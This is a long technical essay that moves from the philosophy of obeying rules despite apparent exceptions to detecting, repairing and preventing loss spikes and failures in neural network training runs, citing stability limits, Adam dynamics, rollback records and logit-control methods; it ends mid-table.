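Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, makes a stronger version of the argument in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008). He defends rules that a person keeps even after thinking of a convincing reason to break them. In his example, if you conclude that it is right to kill an innocent person who has helped you, you are much more likely to be mistaken than correct. More thought doesn't necessarily help, because the bias that produced the argument can also make it seem convincing. A person looking for permission will tend to examine the objections to her plan more critically than the plan itself.

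In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer concedes more to Smart. A rule is a generalisation, so it will sometimes forbid what its purpose would allow. A restaurant that bans dogs to prevent disturbance also keeps out quiet ones. If the staff had to admit any dog that seemed quiet, they would have to judge every dog, just as they would without a ban.

That explains why the owner might insist on the ban, but it doesn't give a customer who is certain about her own dog a reason to comply. Schauer calls this the asymmetry of authority. A rule-maker can be right to demand obedience from everyone, because she can't tell who has correctly identified an exception, even though a particular person can be right to disobey. He thinks people's unreliable judgement is mainly a reason for those in charge to impose and enforce rules.

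### When the reply fails

The argument from unreliable judgement is weaker when exceptions are common. If 30% of cases are true exceptions and the person is as error-prone as before, she is right 89% of the time when she believes she has found one. Telling her to distrust herself would then be bad advice, and the rule would be too broad and need rewriting.

The reply also fails when she can verify the exception without relying on the judgement in doubt. For example, a crew can check a gauge to see whether they have too little fuel to go around, and wanting to land doesn't change the reading. Rule-makers can write exceptions like this into the rule. "Unless the landing looks safe" would be a bad exception because it depends on the judgement that the rule is meant to replace.

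Bias can also favour obeying the rule. An official who will be blamed for any accident after allowing an exception, but not for the losses from needless caution, has a motive to see no exceptions. The opening assumption was that people want to go ahead. When they want to hold back, we should be as suspicious of their belief that a case is ordinary as Hare and Yudkowsky are of the belief that a case is exceptional.

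Wrongly obeying a rule may also do more harm than wrongly breaking it. If it does ten times as much harm, then in the example with 1% exceptions, a 15% chance of being right is enough to justify breaking the rule. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for acts such as killing, where a mistaken exception is terrible and mistaken obedience is usually much less harmful. It is weaker for a rule against leaving a building during a storm, since the building may catch fire.

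The argument for deferring to a rule works only if the rule-maker's judgement was better than that of the person following it, and it may not have been. The rule-maker may have had less information, written the rule for different conditions or been under pressure too. For example, the Kimi K2 cap on attention logits would be a poor rule for a model that works well with much larger logits, even if that model's engineers were badly biased.

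Having someone else decide on exceptions can make the decisions more reliable, but only if that person isn't under the same pressure. At NASA, the manager responsible for the booster rockets both imposed the constraint on the seals and waived it.

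## How well warning signs predict failed training runs

Engineers can have software check a training run, which removes most of the pressure that led NASA's managers to waive their own constraint. But the check only works if the warning sign behaves differently in runs that fail and runs that succeed. The best-understood candidate is the curvature of the loss, because in a simple case training diverges when the curvature exceeds an exact limit.

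### The stability limit

Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as a parameter moves. Take a model with a single parameter, at a distance $x$ from its best value, and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$, where $c$ is the curvature. The gradient is $cx$. With a learning rate of $h$, one step of gradient descent changes the error from $x$ to

$$x - hcx = (1-hc)\,x$$

The error shrinks only if the factor $1-hc$ is between $-1$ and 1. For positive curvature, this means that $c$ must be below $2/h$.

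If the learning rate is 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. With a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the error by $-0.9$. The parameter jumps past its best value every time but lands slightly closer, and after 50 steps the error is 0.5% of its initial size. With a curvature of 21, the factor is $-1.1$, and after 50 steps the error is 117 times its initial size.

The curvature of a real model's loss depends on the direction in which its many parameters move. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature in every direction, and its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the highest curvature. If the loss were exactly quadratic, training would diverge whenever the sharpness was above $2/h$, where $h$ is the learning rate. The sharpness would then be an ideal warning sign, because engineers could calculate the threshold from the learning rate they had chosen.

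### Healthy runs at the limit

Cohen and colleagues showed in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that successful runs reach this limit too. Under ordinary gradient descent, the sharpness rises until it is close to $2/h$ and then stays there. The loss keeps falling over the long run, though not at every step. Lowering the learning rate raises the limit but doesn't reliably keep a run away from it, because the sharpness tends to climb to the new limit.

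*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work on why these runs survive. The loss of a neural network isn't quadratic, so its curvature changes as the parameters move. When the sharpness passes the limit, the resulting instability can push the parameters towards a flatter region, where training is stable again.

Training can continue even when the largest curvatures are well above the stability limit of $2/h$, where $h$ is the learning rate. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) trained a small transformer in which several of the largest curvatures were 5% to 14% above this limit. On a quadratic loss, an excess of 10% would multiply the error by about 9,000 in 50 steps. In the transformer, the curvature along the step the optimiser took was equal to the limit, and training continued. Farid also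 warns that the usual way of estimating sharpness can give too low a value in such a run, because several directions have almost the same curvature and their order changes at every step.

An alarm that sounds whenever the sharpness exceeds $2/h$ might catch every divergence, but it would also sound in most healthy gradient descent runs. With a false-alarm rate close to 100%, an alarm would barely change the estimated odds that a run will fail. A blanket rule against approaching the limit would be no better, because it would forbid the condition in which gradient descent normally works.

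### How Adam can cause a spike

Most language models train with Adam or a close relative of it. Adam adjusts the step for each parameter according to the recent size of that parameter's gradient. It keeps a running average $v$ of the squared gradient $g^2$, called the second moment:

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

It also keeps a running average of the gradient itself, and moves the parameter by $h/\sqrt{v_t}$ times that average. Stability therefore depends on the effective curvature, which is the curvature divided by $\sqrt{v_t}$. The effective curvature can rise even if the shape of the loss doesn't change.

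Bai and colleagues demonstrated this on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, whose curvature is always 1. Gradient descent converges on it at any learning rate $h$ below 2. With Adam, at far lower learning rates, the loss fell steadily and then spiked. Averaging the gradient over several steps, at the usual setting, raises the stability limit from $2/h$ to $38/h$, so a spike should begin when $h/\sqrt{v}$ reaches 38. This happened at each learning rate they tried.

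The instability starts because training is going well: as the error shrinks, so do the gradients, until $g^2$ is negligible compared with $v$. After that, $v$ is multiplied by $\beta_2$ at every step. This raises the effective curvature, which eventually passes the limit, and the error starts to grow. But $v$ keeps falling until the gradient is large enough to affect the average. In one run with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the effective curvature crossed the limit at step 782 and $v$ didn't recover until step 845. At that rate of decay, the effective curvature would have risen to about 37% above the limit by then. Once $v$ grew again, the effective curvature fell and the loss recovered. In a run with $\beta_2 = 0.5$ and less averaging of the gradient, $v$ responded almost at once, and the loss oscillated without a spike.

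This suggests watching for $v$ to decay at the rate set by $\beta_2$. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the second moment of some parameters shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step before each of seven spikes. This supports high sensitivity, but $v$ should decay in the same way during any quiet stretch of training, and Bai and colleagues don't report how often that happened without a spike, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. They have better evidence that the decay helps cause spikes, which became less frequent when they lowered $\beta_2$, including in a language model with 187 million parameters.

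### Curvature along the gradient

High curvature in some direction does little harm while the parameters hardly move that way. Bai and colleagues therefore looked at the curvature along the gradient $g$. For ordinary gradient descent with Hessian $H$, one step changes the loss by about

$$-h\,\lVert g\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h^2\,g^{\top}Hg$$

The loss rises if the second term is larger than the first, which happens when

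$$\frac{g^{\top}Hg}{\lVert g\rVert^2} > \frac{2}{h}$$

The left side is the curvature along the gradient. For Adam, they put the effective curvature into the same formula.

In a two-layer network trained with Adam, the largest effective curvature exceeded the limit at 10 time steps, but only 7 spikes occurred, so an alarm triggered at each of those steps would have been false at least 3 times. Spikes occurred only when the curvature along the gradient was also above the limit.

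However, the better measure, curvature along the gradient, gave less warning. In another small network, it crossed the limit at step 184, just as the loss spiked, whereas the largest effective curvature crossed at step 179. This is expected from the derivation, because crossing the limit is an approximate test of whether the next step will raise the loss, so it comes close to detecting the spike itself.

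A late alarm can still be useful if the remedy works immediately. Bai and colleagues repeated that run and, at step 184, limited the effective curvature by adding a larger constant to $\sqrt{v}$. The spike disappeared. However, they already knew from the first run when to act, so the repeat tested the remedy more than the alarm.

These small networks all trained on the full training set at every step. The 10-million-parameter transformer trained on random batches, and the resulting noise pushed the measure over the limit for single steps without causing a spike. To filter out such steps, Bai and colleagues took the smallest of the values at steps $t-1$, $t$ and $t+1$. The times when this minimum exceeded the limit matched all seven spikes.

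The measure caught all seven spikes, but that is a small sample, and all seven came from one run. At the usual 95% confidence level, it could still miss up to 35% of spikes in the long run. Bai and colleagues designed the three-step version after seeing that brief excesses were harmless, and they don't report a count on runs they hadn't used to design it. Because the three-step version includes step $t+1$, nobody could calculate it in time to act at step $t$. For the 187-million-parameter model, they show only one representative spike.

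A larger problem for the check is that many spikes are harmless. In further experiments with transformers trained on 1,800 sequences and tested on 200, Bai and colleagues sorted spikes by what happened next:

| Type of spike | Before the spike | After the spike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | Both losses falling | Both losses go on falling |
| Benign | Low training loss, high test loss | Test loss drops quickly |
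| Malignant | Both losses low | Training loss recovers, test loss doesn't |
| Catastrophic | Both losses low | Neither loss recovers |

The curvature along the gradient exceeded the limit in all four types of spike. So even if this measure predicted every spike, it would flag the harmless ones along with the harmful ones. Someone using it to decide whether to intervene could get a false alarm for every harmless spike.

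### The gradient norm in a 375-billion-parameter run

The gradient norm, or overall size of the gradient, is much easier to measure than curvature, and most training software already records it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, tests it as a warning sign on a much larger scale (the name is unrelated to Kimi K2). The paper covers six openly released language models. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. It trained on 15.1 trillion tokens over 450,000 steps, in two phases with different mixtures of data.

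To count spikes, the team compared the loss $y_t$ at each step with its median $m_t$ over a preceding window as long as 1% of the run. They divided the difference by a measure of the usual fluctuation:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of the loss from its rolling median within the window, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A spike starts when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends when $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps. A few extreme values barely affect a median, so one spike doesn't hide the next.

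The detector counts two very different increases in loss as one spike each. In the first, the loss rose from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07. This increase of 0.18 was about 15 times the usual fluctuation, but it lasted a single step and training continued unaffected. In the second, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps, in a stretch of training that the team later discarded.

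The base rate varied widely. The next table leaves out spikes in discarded stretches.

| Model (parameters) | Steps | Spikes | Spikes per 100,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 11 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 20 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 37 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 9 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 40 |
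| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 30 |

The models with 3.7 billion and 36 billion parameters trained on the same batches in the same order, with the same peak learning rate, yet one had more than seven times as many spikes as the other. So looking for bad batches can't be enough to predict spikes. An alarm level that suits one model may also produce mostly false alarms in another because spikes are rarer there.

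For the largest model, the team estimated how the probability of a spike starting at a given step depends on the gradient norm in the steps before it, adjusting for how recently the run had restarted or spiked and how many spikes it had just had. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the gradient norm over the last ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. A rise between 11 and 100 steps earlier made no measurable difference in either phase.

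Spikes are rare, so an odds ratio of 1.9 adds little absolute risk. In the first phase, about one step in 2,500 started a spike, and a rise of one standard deviation increases the risk to about one in 1,300. *K2-Horizon* doesn't give error rates, but we can estimate them by assuming that the logarithm of the gradient norm follows one bell curve before spikes and another at other times, with the same spread. An odds ratio of 1.9 then means that the average is 0.64 standard deviations higher before a spike, and the error rates follow from the overlap of the two curves.

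| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity, phase 1 | Sensitivity, phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 16% | 15% |
| 20% | 42% | 40% |
| 50% | 74% | 72% |

At a false-alarm rate of 20%, this is slightly worse than the weaker check in the earlier cost example, which caught half of all failures. At 5%, the alarm would sound on about 10,500 of the 210,000 steps in phase 1 and catch about 13 of the 83 spikes, or roughly 800 alarms per spike caught. Real gradient norms probably have more extreme values than a bell curve, so a very high alarm threshold might do better than this estimate.

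The warning also gives little notice. A rise in the last ten steps before a spike may be part of the spike itself, so the team don't treat it as an independent warning. Their result is still the strongest evidence available here about spikes in large runs, because their analysis includes the steps without a spike.

This applies only to the gradient norm of the whole model, though. Bai and colleagues often saw gradients shrink in particular layers before a spike, which the whole-model norm could easily hide. Any such build-up to a spike would also be faster in this run, because it used $\beta_2 = 0.95$. If the gradient is negligible, $\sqrt{v}$ halves in about 27 steps, compared with almost 1,400 at $\beta_2 = 0.999$. A per-layer measure might therefore give a few dozen steps of warning, but nobody has shown this in a run of that size.

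A monitor that tracks only the loss can miss some problems. During a later stage of training, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's scores on two standard tests dropped by about 28 and 15 percentage points with no spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next evaluation.

### Predicting the outcome of a whole run

Whether a run's settings will work at all is easier to predict than when a generally healthy run will spike. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained 23,788 small image classifiers, using three types of network and two sets of images, for up to 15 epochs (passes through the training data). They varied the learning rate, the batch size, the weight decay (a pull that keeps parameters small) and whether the network normalised its activations. A run failed if its loss diverged numerically or its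 final accuracy was below a fixed level, such as 45% for one of the six combinations of network and image set.

They then trained a model to predict the outcome from the four settings and the first five epochs of telemetry (measurements recorded during training), including the loss, the accuracy, the growth of the weights, and how consistently the gradients pointed the same way. On runs they had set aside, the model ranked a failing run as riskier than a successful one more than 99% of the time for every combination.

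Naik and colleagues report that the model missed 19 of 289 failures, a sensitivity of 93.4%. This count seems to be for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images, where the model correctly ranked 99.3% of pairs of one failed and one successful run. If so, the false-alarm rate $f$ can't be more than about 11%. Every missed failure scored below the alarm level and every false alarm scored above it, so the model ranked each pairing of the two wrongly. These pairings make up $0.066f$ of all pairs, and the model ranked only 0.7% of all pairs wrongly.

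By this measure, the check is better than both checks in the earlier cost example. But a run that the model cleared still had about a 4% chance of failing, because about 37% of the runs in that test failed. If only 2% of runs failed and the error rates stayed the same, up to 85% of the alarms would be false.

The error rates would probably be different in an ordinary search for good settings. Naik and colleagues deliberately chose many settings close to the boundary between success and failure, which made prediction harder. But some test runs probably had settings very similar to those of runs the model had learned from, which made prediction easier. The sensitivity also excludes runs that had already failed by the fifth epoch.

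Most of the missed failures looked like moderately successful runs for five epochs, then either levelled off just below the required accuracy or collapsed. Such borderline cases are plausibly the hardest to predict, especially if the boundary between success and failure is as intricate as the fractal boundaries in Sohl-Dickstein's experiments. Naik and colleagues never repeated settings with a different random seed, so they can't say how many of these misses were due to chance.

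Much of the model's predictive accuracy came from information available before training. When it predicted final accuracy for the ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10, adding the four settings to the loss and accuracy curves reduced its average error from about 7.5 to 4.0 percentage points. In a separate comparison without the settings, measurements of the gradients and weights improved the ranking of runs by 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points. Engineers who know that certain settings usually fail can rule them out before starting a run.

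The method also depends on having many earlier runs of a similar kind. Naik and colleagues trained a model on ResNet-18 runs and used it to predict which simpler networks would have above-average accuracy on the same images. It ranked 71.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 99.8% for a model trained on runs of those simpler networks. Other transfers worked much better, so it is hard to foresee how much worse the predictions will be in a new setting. The developers of a very large language model don't have thousands of comparable runs, and they care most about a single run that they have already chosen to start.

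### Gradual failures and reinforcement learning

Warnings can come earlier when a failure develops gradually. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) studied image models that learn without labels and sometimes collapse, representing different images in nearly the same way. Yang's indicator uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether separate clusters can form. In one gradual collapse, the indicator changed 8 epochs before a standard measure of cluster accuracy did. In an arithmetic experiment, it crossed its threshold within about 40 steps, but test accuracy didn't start to improve until thousands of steps later. Crossing the threshold can therefore show that a change has become possible without showing when it will happen.

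In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on runs that used one or a few graphics processors, lists warning signs for this kind of training and what an engineer should check first for each. Entropy, in the table below, measures how varied the model's choices are.

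| Symptom | First things to check |
| --- | --- |
| The reward stays at zero | Variation in reward between answers, and the code that extracts the answer |
| The reward rises but test scores fall | The separate parts of the reward, and the model's behaviour |
| Entropy collapses and then explodes | Entropy, the spread of rewards, and the length of answers |
| The reward isn't zero, but the share of problems solved stays flat | Whether the model can solve the task at all, and how rarely it earns a reward |

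The symptoms in Verma's guide are mainly useful for diagnosis, since an engineer who sees one usually has a problem already. Verma organises the guide around runs that broke, which helps engineers find faults. But those runs, like Boettiger and Hastings's historical collapses, can't provide a false-alarm rate.

The time available to respond also varies. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent's entropy collapsed at step 30. In another, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. An engineer watching only the reward would have thought the second run was succeeding, but a separate accuracy test could have revealed the problem long before the end.

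Such a test has to be large enough to give a reliable result. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it from 36 samples to 500. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 8 percentage points on 36 questions and about 2 on 500. If each test used 36 new questions, an unchanged model would appear to lose 10 points or more from one test to the next about one time in five.

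## Standing prevention and case-by-case repair in training

Many spikes come with no warning sign that engineers can monitor, or with one that appears only a few steps ahead. Most of the protection in a large run therefore comes from changing the recipe before the run starts or making repairs after a spike. Engineers still have to judge each repair case by case, deciding whether the spike will pass or they should return to an earlier checkpoint.

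### Rolling back and skipping data

In 2022, the team training PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, saw roughly 20 loss spikes. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting the batch size during training, reports that the team went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that triggered it. Twenty such repairs discard about 2,000 steps, plus any run between each spike and the decision to go back. The developers of OPT, a Meta model from the same year, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

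Skipping a batch makes the most sense if bad data cause loss spikes. The PaLM team tested this by training on the same batches starting from different checkpoints, and the spikes didn't recur. So a batch seems to trigger a spike only when the model is already in a susceptible state, and skipping the batch may leave the model in that state.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a model with 162 million parameters. They skipped any batch whose loss differed from that of the previous 1,000 steps by more than 7 standard deviations, and restored the optimiser's state from one or two steps earlier. This only postponed the spikes. Ignoring the worst 0.2% of tokens removed the large spikes, but the model learned less well.

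The text that triggers a loss spike can be ordinary. At the peak of one spike, the model's input was a passage about a war commemoration that ended in "The Command". The correct continuation was "ery", making "Commandery", but the model gave "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss was 610. When Chen and colleagues replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. Nothing obvious about the passage would have led a filter for bad data to remove it.

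These were fast spikes in a small model with a deliberately high learning rate. Chen and colleagues also rolled back only one or two steps, compared with about 100 for PaLM, so a longer rollback might have changed the model's state enough to help.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter language model Ling, describes a milder repair. When the loss spikes, the software skips that update and puts the data back at a random later point, so the model still learns from it. If the spike persists, the software also lowers the learning rate. According to the report, this made benchmark gains steadier, but spikes are difficult to eliminate completely.

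### Deciding which spikes to repair

Rolling back after every spike would waste computing, because many spikes pass within a few steps. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report on an earlier 70-billion-parameter model, describes a policy of rolling back only for wide spikes. The team had seen that wide spikes sometimes made the model worse at later tasks. *Every FLOP Counts* also reports that wide spikes can lower benchmark scores almost to the level of random guessing.

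Farid uses a loss with two parameters to show how a narrow spike can correct itself. The loss is shaped like a valley with steep walls at one end and gentle walls at the other. At a learning rate of 0.95, training is stable only where the curvature is below 2.11. A run that starts at the steep end overshoots the valley floor, and its loss rises tenfold within two steps. Bouncing between the walls then carries it to the gentler end, where it settles at a curvature of 2.01. Rolling this run back would return it to the steep end. Farid adds that nobody yet knows whether spikes in large runs happen this way.

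The K2-V2 software separates wide loss spikes from narrow ones by checking the most recent steps. It restarts the run if the lowest loss in that window is above one threshold, meaning the loss has stayed high, and the highest loss is above a second, larger threshold.

The team used the same design for the 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model. Every 30 minutes, a monitor checked for 10 consecutive steps with every loss above 0.97 and at least one above 1.2. A loss that stays above 2 for 151 steps meets these conditions, but a single-step spike to 1.07 can't.

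This monitor has to wait to distinguish wide spikes from narrow ones, so it can't prevent a spike. It also needs new thresholds whenever the normal loss changes. In the second phase of training, which used different data, the loss still averaged 0.98 over the last 1,000 steps. Under the thresholds above, ordinary training would often have met the first condition, so a single step above 1.2 could have triggered a rollback.

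### Forty rollbacks in one model

*K2-Horizon* has an unusually complete record of repairs. After a spike, the team normally resumed from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back. The next table counts only rollbacks, which went back further than that. The last column shows how many of all the spikes occurred in training that the team later discarded.

| Model (parameters) | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps | Spikes in discarded stretches |
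| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 billion | 3 | 6,005 | 3% |
| 3.7 billion | 1 | 453 | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 43 | 22,124 | 21% |
| 32 billion | 13 | 2,747 | 5% |
| 36 billion | 5 | 2,072 | 9% |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 29 | 4,217 | 69% |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 11 | 3,761 | 35% |

Rollbacks and restarts kept many spikes out of the largest model's final history. But the 69% overstates how many separate problems they removed, because a replay that spikes again at the same step counts as another spike.

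The worst stretch came late in the first phase. The loss was around 0.9 until about step 199,555, when it rose to roughly 18. Training restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500, but the spike kept coming back. Of ten resumes, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The team then went back to step 196,000. This replay passed the steps where the loss had spiked without another spike, and so did four later resumes at step 199,500.

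This fits the PaLM result. If the replay used the same batches in the same order, the data alone can't have caused the spike, and 3,500 steps of retraining must have changed the model's state enough to avoid it.

But the run was still fragile. More spikes came near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. At the last of these, the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past the spike only after a rollback to step 200,000. If each attempt had even a 10% chance of success, the probability of forty failures in a row would be only 1.5%, so the evidence against that checkpoint was strong long before the fortieth attempt.

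The K2 Team set no limit on such repeats because, they argue, repeated failures at one step alert an engineer, who can then decide how far to go back. Software that counted the failures would waste less time. After three or four, it could alert the engineer or go back further by itself.

### How prevention keeps logits small

Standing prevention needs a specific target, and output logits are a common one. They tend to drift up or down together. Chen and colleagues, building on earlier work, trace this drift to the optimiser.

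For each word $i$ in the vocabulary, the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's logit is $p_i - y_i$, where $p_i$ is the model's probability for the word and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. The probabilities and the $y_i$ each sum to one, so the gradients sum to zero. The model uses output vectors to compute the logits, and ordinary gradient descent therefore leaves the average of these vectors unchanged.

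Adam breaks this balance because it divides each gradient by its own $\sqrt{v}$, which is usually small for rare words. Suppose two words have gradients of 1 and $-1$ and $\sqrt{v}$ values of 2 and 0.5. At a learning rate of $h$, gradient descent moves them by $-h$ and $+h$, which average to zero. Adam moves them by $-0.5h$ and $+2h$, an average of $+0.75h$. Many such steps can add up to a large drift.

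The PaLM team introduced z-loss to hold output logits down. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,(\log Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Adding $c$ to every logit also adds $c$ to $\log Z$, so the penalty changes even though the ordinary loss doesn't. At the usual setting, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the penalty grows from 0.01 when $\log Z$ is 10 to 1 when $\log Z$ is 100. Its gradient with respect to logit $i$ is $2\lambda p_i \log Z$, which pushes down hardest on the words with the highest predicted probability.

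Logit centring subtracts the average output vector from every output vector after each training step, which keeps the average logit at zero for any input. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change the model's predictions.

Query-key normalisation limits attention logits but not output logits. Chen and colleagues used it in every run, and many runs still failed at the output layer. A training recipe may therefore need a separate preventive measure for each warning sign.

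Lowering the learning rate affects many warning signs at once. Smaller steps make logits drift more slowly and raise the curvature at which training becomes unstable. The K2-Horizon runs give some indirect evidence for this. The smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, had a steadily falling learning rate and 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of training. In the runs that kept their peak learning rate, the share was 43% to 67%. The K2 Team suggest that the schedule explains the difference, though the smallest model also differed in data and size.

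### Acting on the cause behind the sign

Chen and colleagues mainly studied a slower failure, in which a run looks healthy for most of training, then steadily worsens without recovering. They trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the amount usually considered compute-optimal for that size. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly the same loss for most of training. Then the run with the higher rate began to deteriorate while its output logits grew faster and faster.

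In Chen and colleagues' precision experiment, logits grew in every run that used AdamW (a common version of Adam) throughout, but those runs failed only when the output layer used lower-precision arithmetic. To see why, they recalculated the logits in FP32 from the same internal values and compared them with the ones the model had used. In the failing runs, the rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before the loss diverged.

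Engineers can therefore stop the optimiser from causing the drift, hold the logits down once they start to drift, or keep the arithmetic accurate enough that large logits do no harm.

For the first, Chen and colleagues replaced AdamW only in the output layer, using SGD with momentum (gradient descent that averages recent gradients) instead. SGD doesn't rescale each word's gradient separately, so the gradients still sum to zero. The logits stayed almost flat, and the late failures disappeared even with the output layer in the standard mixed precision.

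| Method | Where it acts | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD with momentum in the output layer | Before the drift starts | A separate learning rate to tune |
| z-loss | On large logits | One extra term in the loss |
| Logit centring | On the average logit | An average over the vocabulary at each step |
| FP32 output layer | On the rounding error | Slower arithmetic and twice the memory for logits |

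With the smallest models, each of these methods prevented the late failures across five random seeds. But at the highest learning rate tested on the 404-million-parameter models, only SGD with momentum remained stable. Every version that used AdamW for the output layer failed, even with z-loss or centring. Centring removes the shared drift completely, so some other problem must also have contributed at that learning rate.

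Chen and colleagues argue that all these methods work by limiting rounding error. The small error in the protected runs is weak support, because holding logits down reduces rounding error whether or not that error causes instability. The FP32 runs are better evidence because the logits grew and training remained stable, though they show stability only for the length of training tested.

Large logits did no harm in FP32, so it may be best to prevent either the cause of the warning sign or the step that turns the sign into a failure. To choose between them, engineers need to know how the failure happens.

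### The same symptom with different causes

Rounding doesn't explain every spike. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes models with up to 1.8 billion parameters that learn from molecules written as text. In some runs the loss suddenly jumped and never came back down, so the researchers tested several possible remedies.

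| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Much lower learning rate | No spikes, but slower learning and a higher final loss |
| Full FP32 precision | No effect |
| Stronger weight decay | Later spikes |
| Smaller initial weights | No improvement |
| Fewer than 10 layers | No spikes |
| Normalising before each layer, with a lower $\beta_2$ | Stable training |

They adopted the remedy in the last row. Lowering $\beta_2$ makes the optimiser's second moment respond faster to new gradients, and it also made spikes less frequent in the experiments by Bai and colleagues. Wadell and colleagues couldn't trace the spikes to particular data, and the spikes still occurred when they shuffled the data differently.

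Copying the FP32 remedy from Chen and colleagues would have slowed the arithmetic without stopping these spikes. Smaller initial weights also had a different effect in *Spike No More* (2023), which reports that they help prevent spikes in language models if the vectors that represent the input words are large enough. Each layer adds its output to its input, so small weights and large input vectors keep any one layer from changing the total too much.

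Adding adjustable gains (learned multipliers) to a normalisation step can help in one place and do harm in another. The developers of NVIDIA's model for tables had to remove the gains from query-key normalisation because the gains let attention logits grow. But when Chen and colleagues compared five pairs of runs with and without gains in the other normalisation layers, all five runs with gains trained smoothly and all five without them had fast spikes.

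### Prevention that makes the model worse or better

Engineers don't simply lower the learning rate until the spikes stop, because every run would then learn more slowly. When Wadell and colleagues lowered it for their chemistry models, they also ended with a higher loss. A model with fewer than 10 layers would also be stable, but probably less capable.

Some prevention methods can also produce a better model. *Spike No More* reports that runs meeting its two conditions tolerated a higher learning rate, which improved the finished models. The benefit of such a method can outweigh its overhead even if the original recipe would never have failed. Engineers need to retune the learning rate after adding prevention, because a comparison at the old rate would miss this gain.

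K2-Horizon's later training suggests that a lower learning rate may make failures milder without making them rarer. After the main run, the 375-billion-parameter model trained for another 57,000 steps. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak over the first 32,500 steps and stayed there for the rest. The team rolled back training three times, or 5.3 times per 100,000 steps, compared with 4.6 in the preceding phase.

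But no rollback went back more than 1,249 steps, and all the spikes at the lowest learning rate were barely large enough to count as spikes. The data and the sequence length also changed, so the learning rate may not be the only reason.

### Large runs with prevention in place

Recent large runs have had mixed results with prevention. The Kimi K2 run capped attention logits and had no spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and had 154 spikes in its final history alone, despite a limit on gradient size and a fairly low $\beta_2$ of 0.95. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what the cap achieved.

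The K2 Team also introduced a new form of normalisation in four of the smaller models. It splits each vector into groups and normalises them separately, which lowers the maximum any single value can reach. The team report that this made training substantially more stable, but one of the four models, with 7 billion parameters, still needed 43 rollbacks.

Marin began its 32-billion-parameter run by judging each spike separately, but its recipe now includes more preventive measures. Chen and colleagues report that the latest version includes z-loss, and that removing it made test models substantially worse.

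Some spikes don't need a new safeguard. The runs in *COPUS* often spiked just after the batch size increased, because the learning rate rose with it while Adam's second moment still reflected the earlier gradients. The updates were too large for a few steps. Engineers schedule the increase, so they know exactly when to expect these spikes, and all the spikes in those runs recovered within a few steps without intervention.

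### When prevention saves computing

Prevention adds overhead to every step, while repair takes computing only when something goes wrong. Let $w$ be the number of discarded steps for each step that the team keeps, $c$ the overhead of prevention per step, and $a$ the share of rollbacks that it prevents. If prevention doesn't change how well the model learns, it saves computing when

$$(1+c)\,\bigl(1+(1-a)w\bigr) < 1+w$$

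If it prevents every rollback, this simplifies to $c < w$.

The K2 Team don't give the total number of discarded steps. If each rollback discards 1,000 steps, the 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps in the first phase of the largest model would discard 13,800, so $w$ would be 13.8%. (This is about 12% of all steps run, including the discarded ones.) Prevention that stopped every rollback would then save computing if its overhead were below 13.8%.

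The record also limits the possible values of $w$, because every rollback went back more than 250 steps and no further than the deepest one. The last column below shows the smallest and largest possible values.

| Model (parameters) | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | $w$ at 1,000 steps each | Possible range of $w$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
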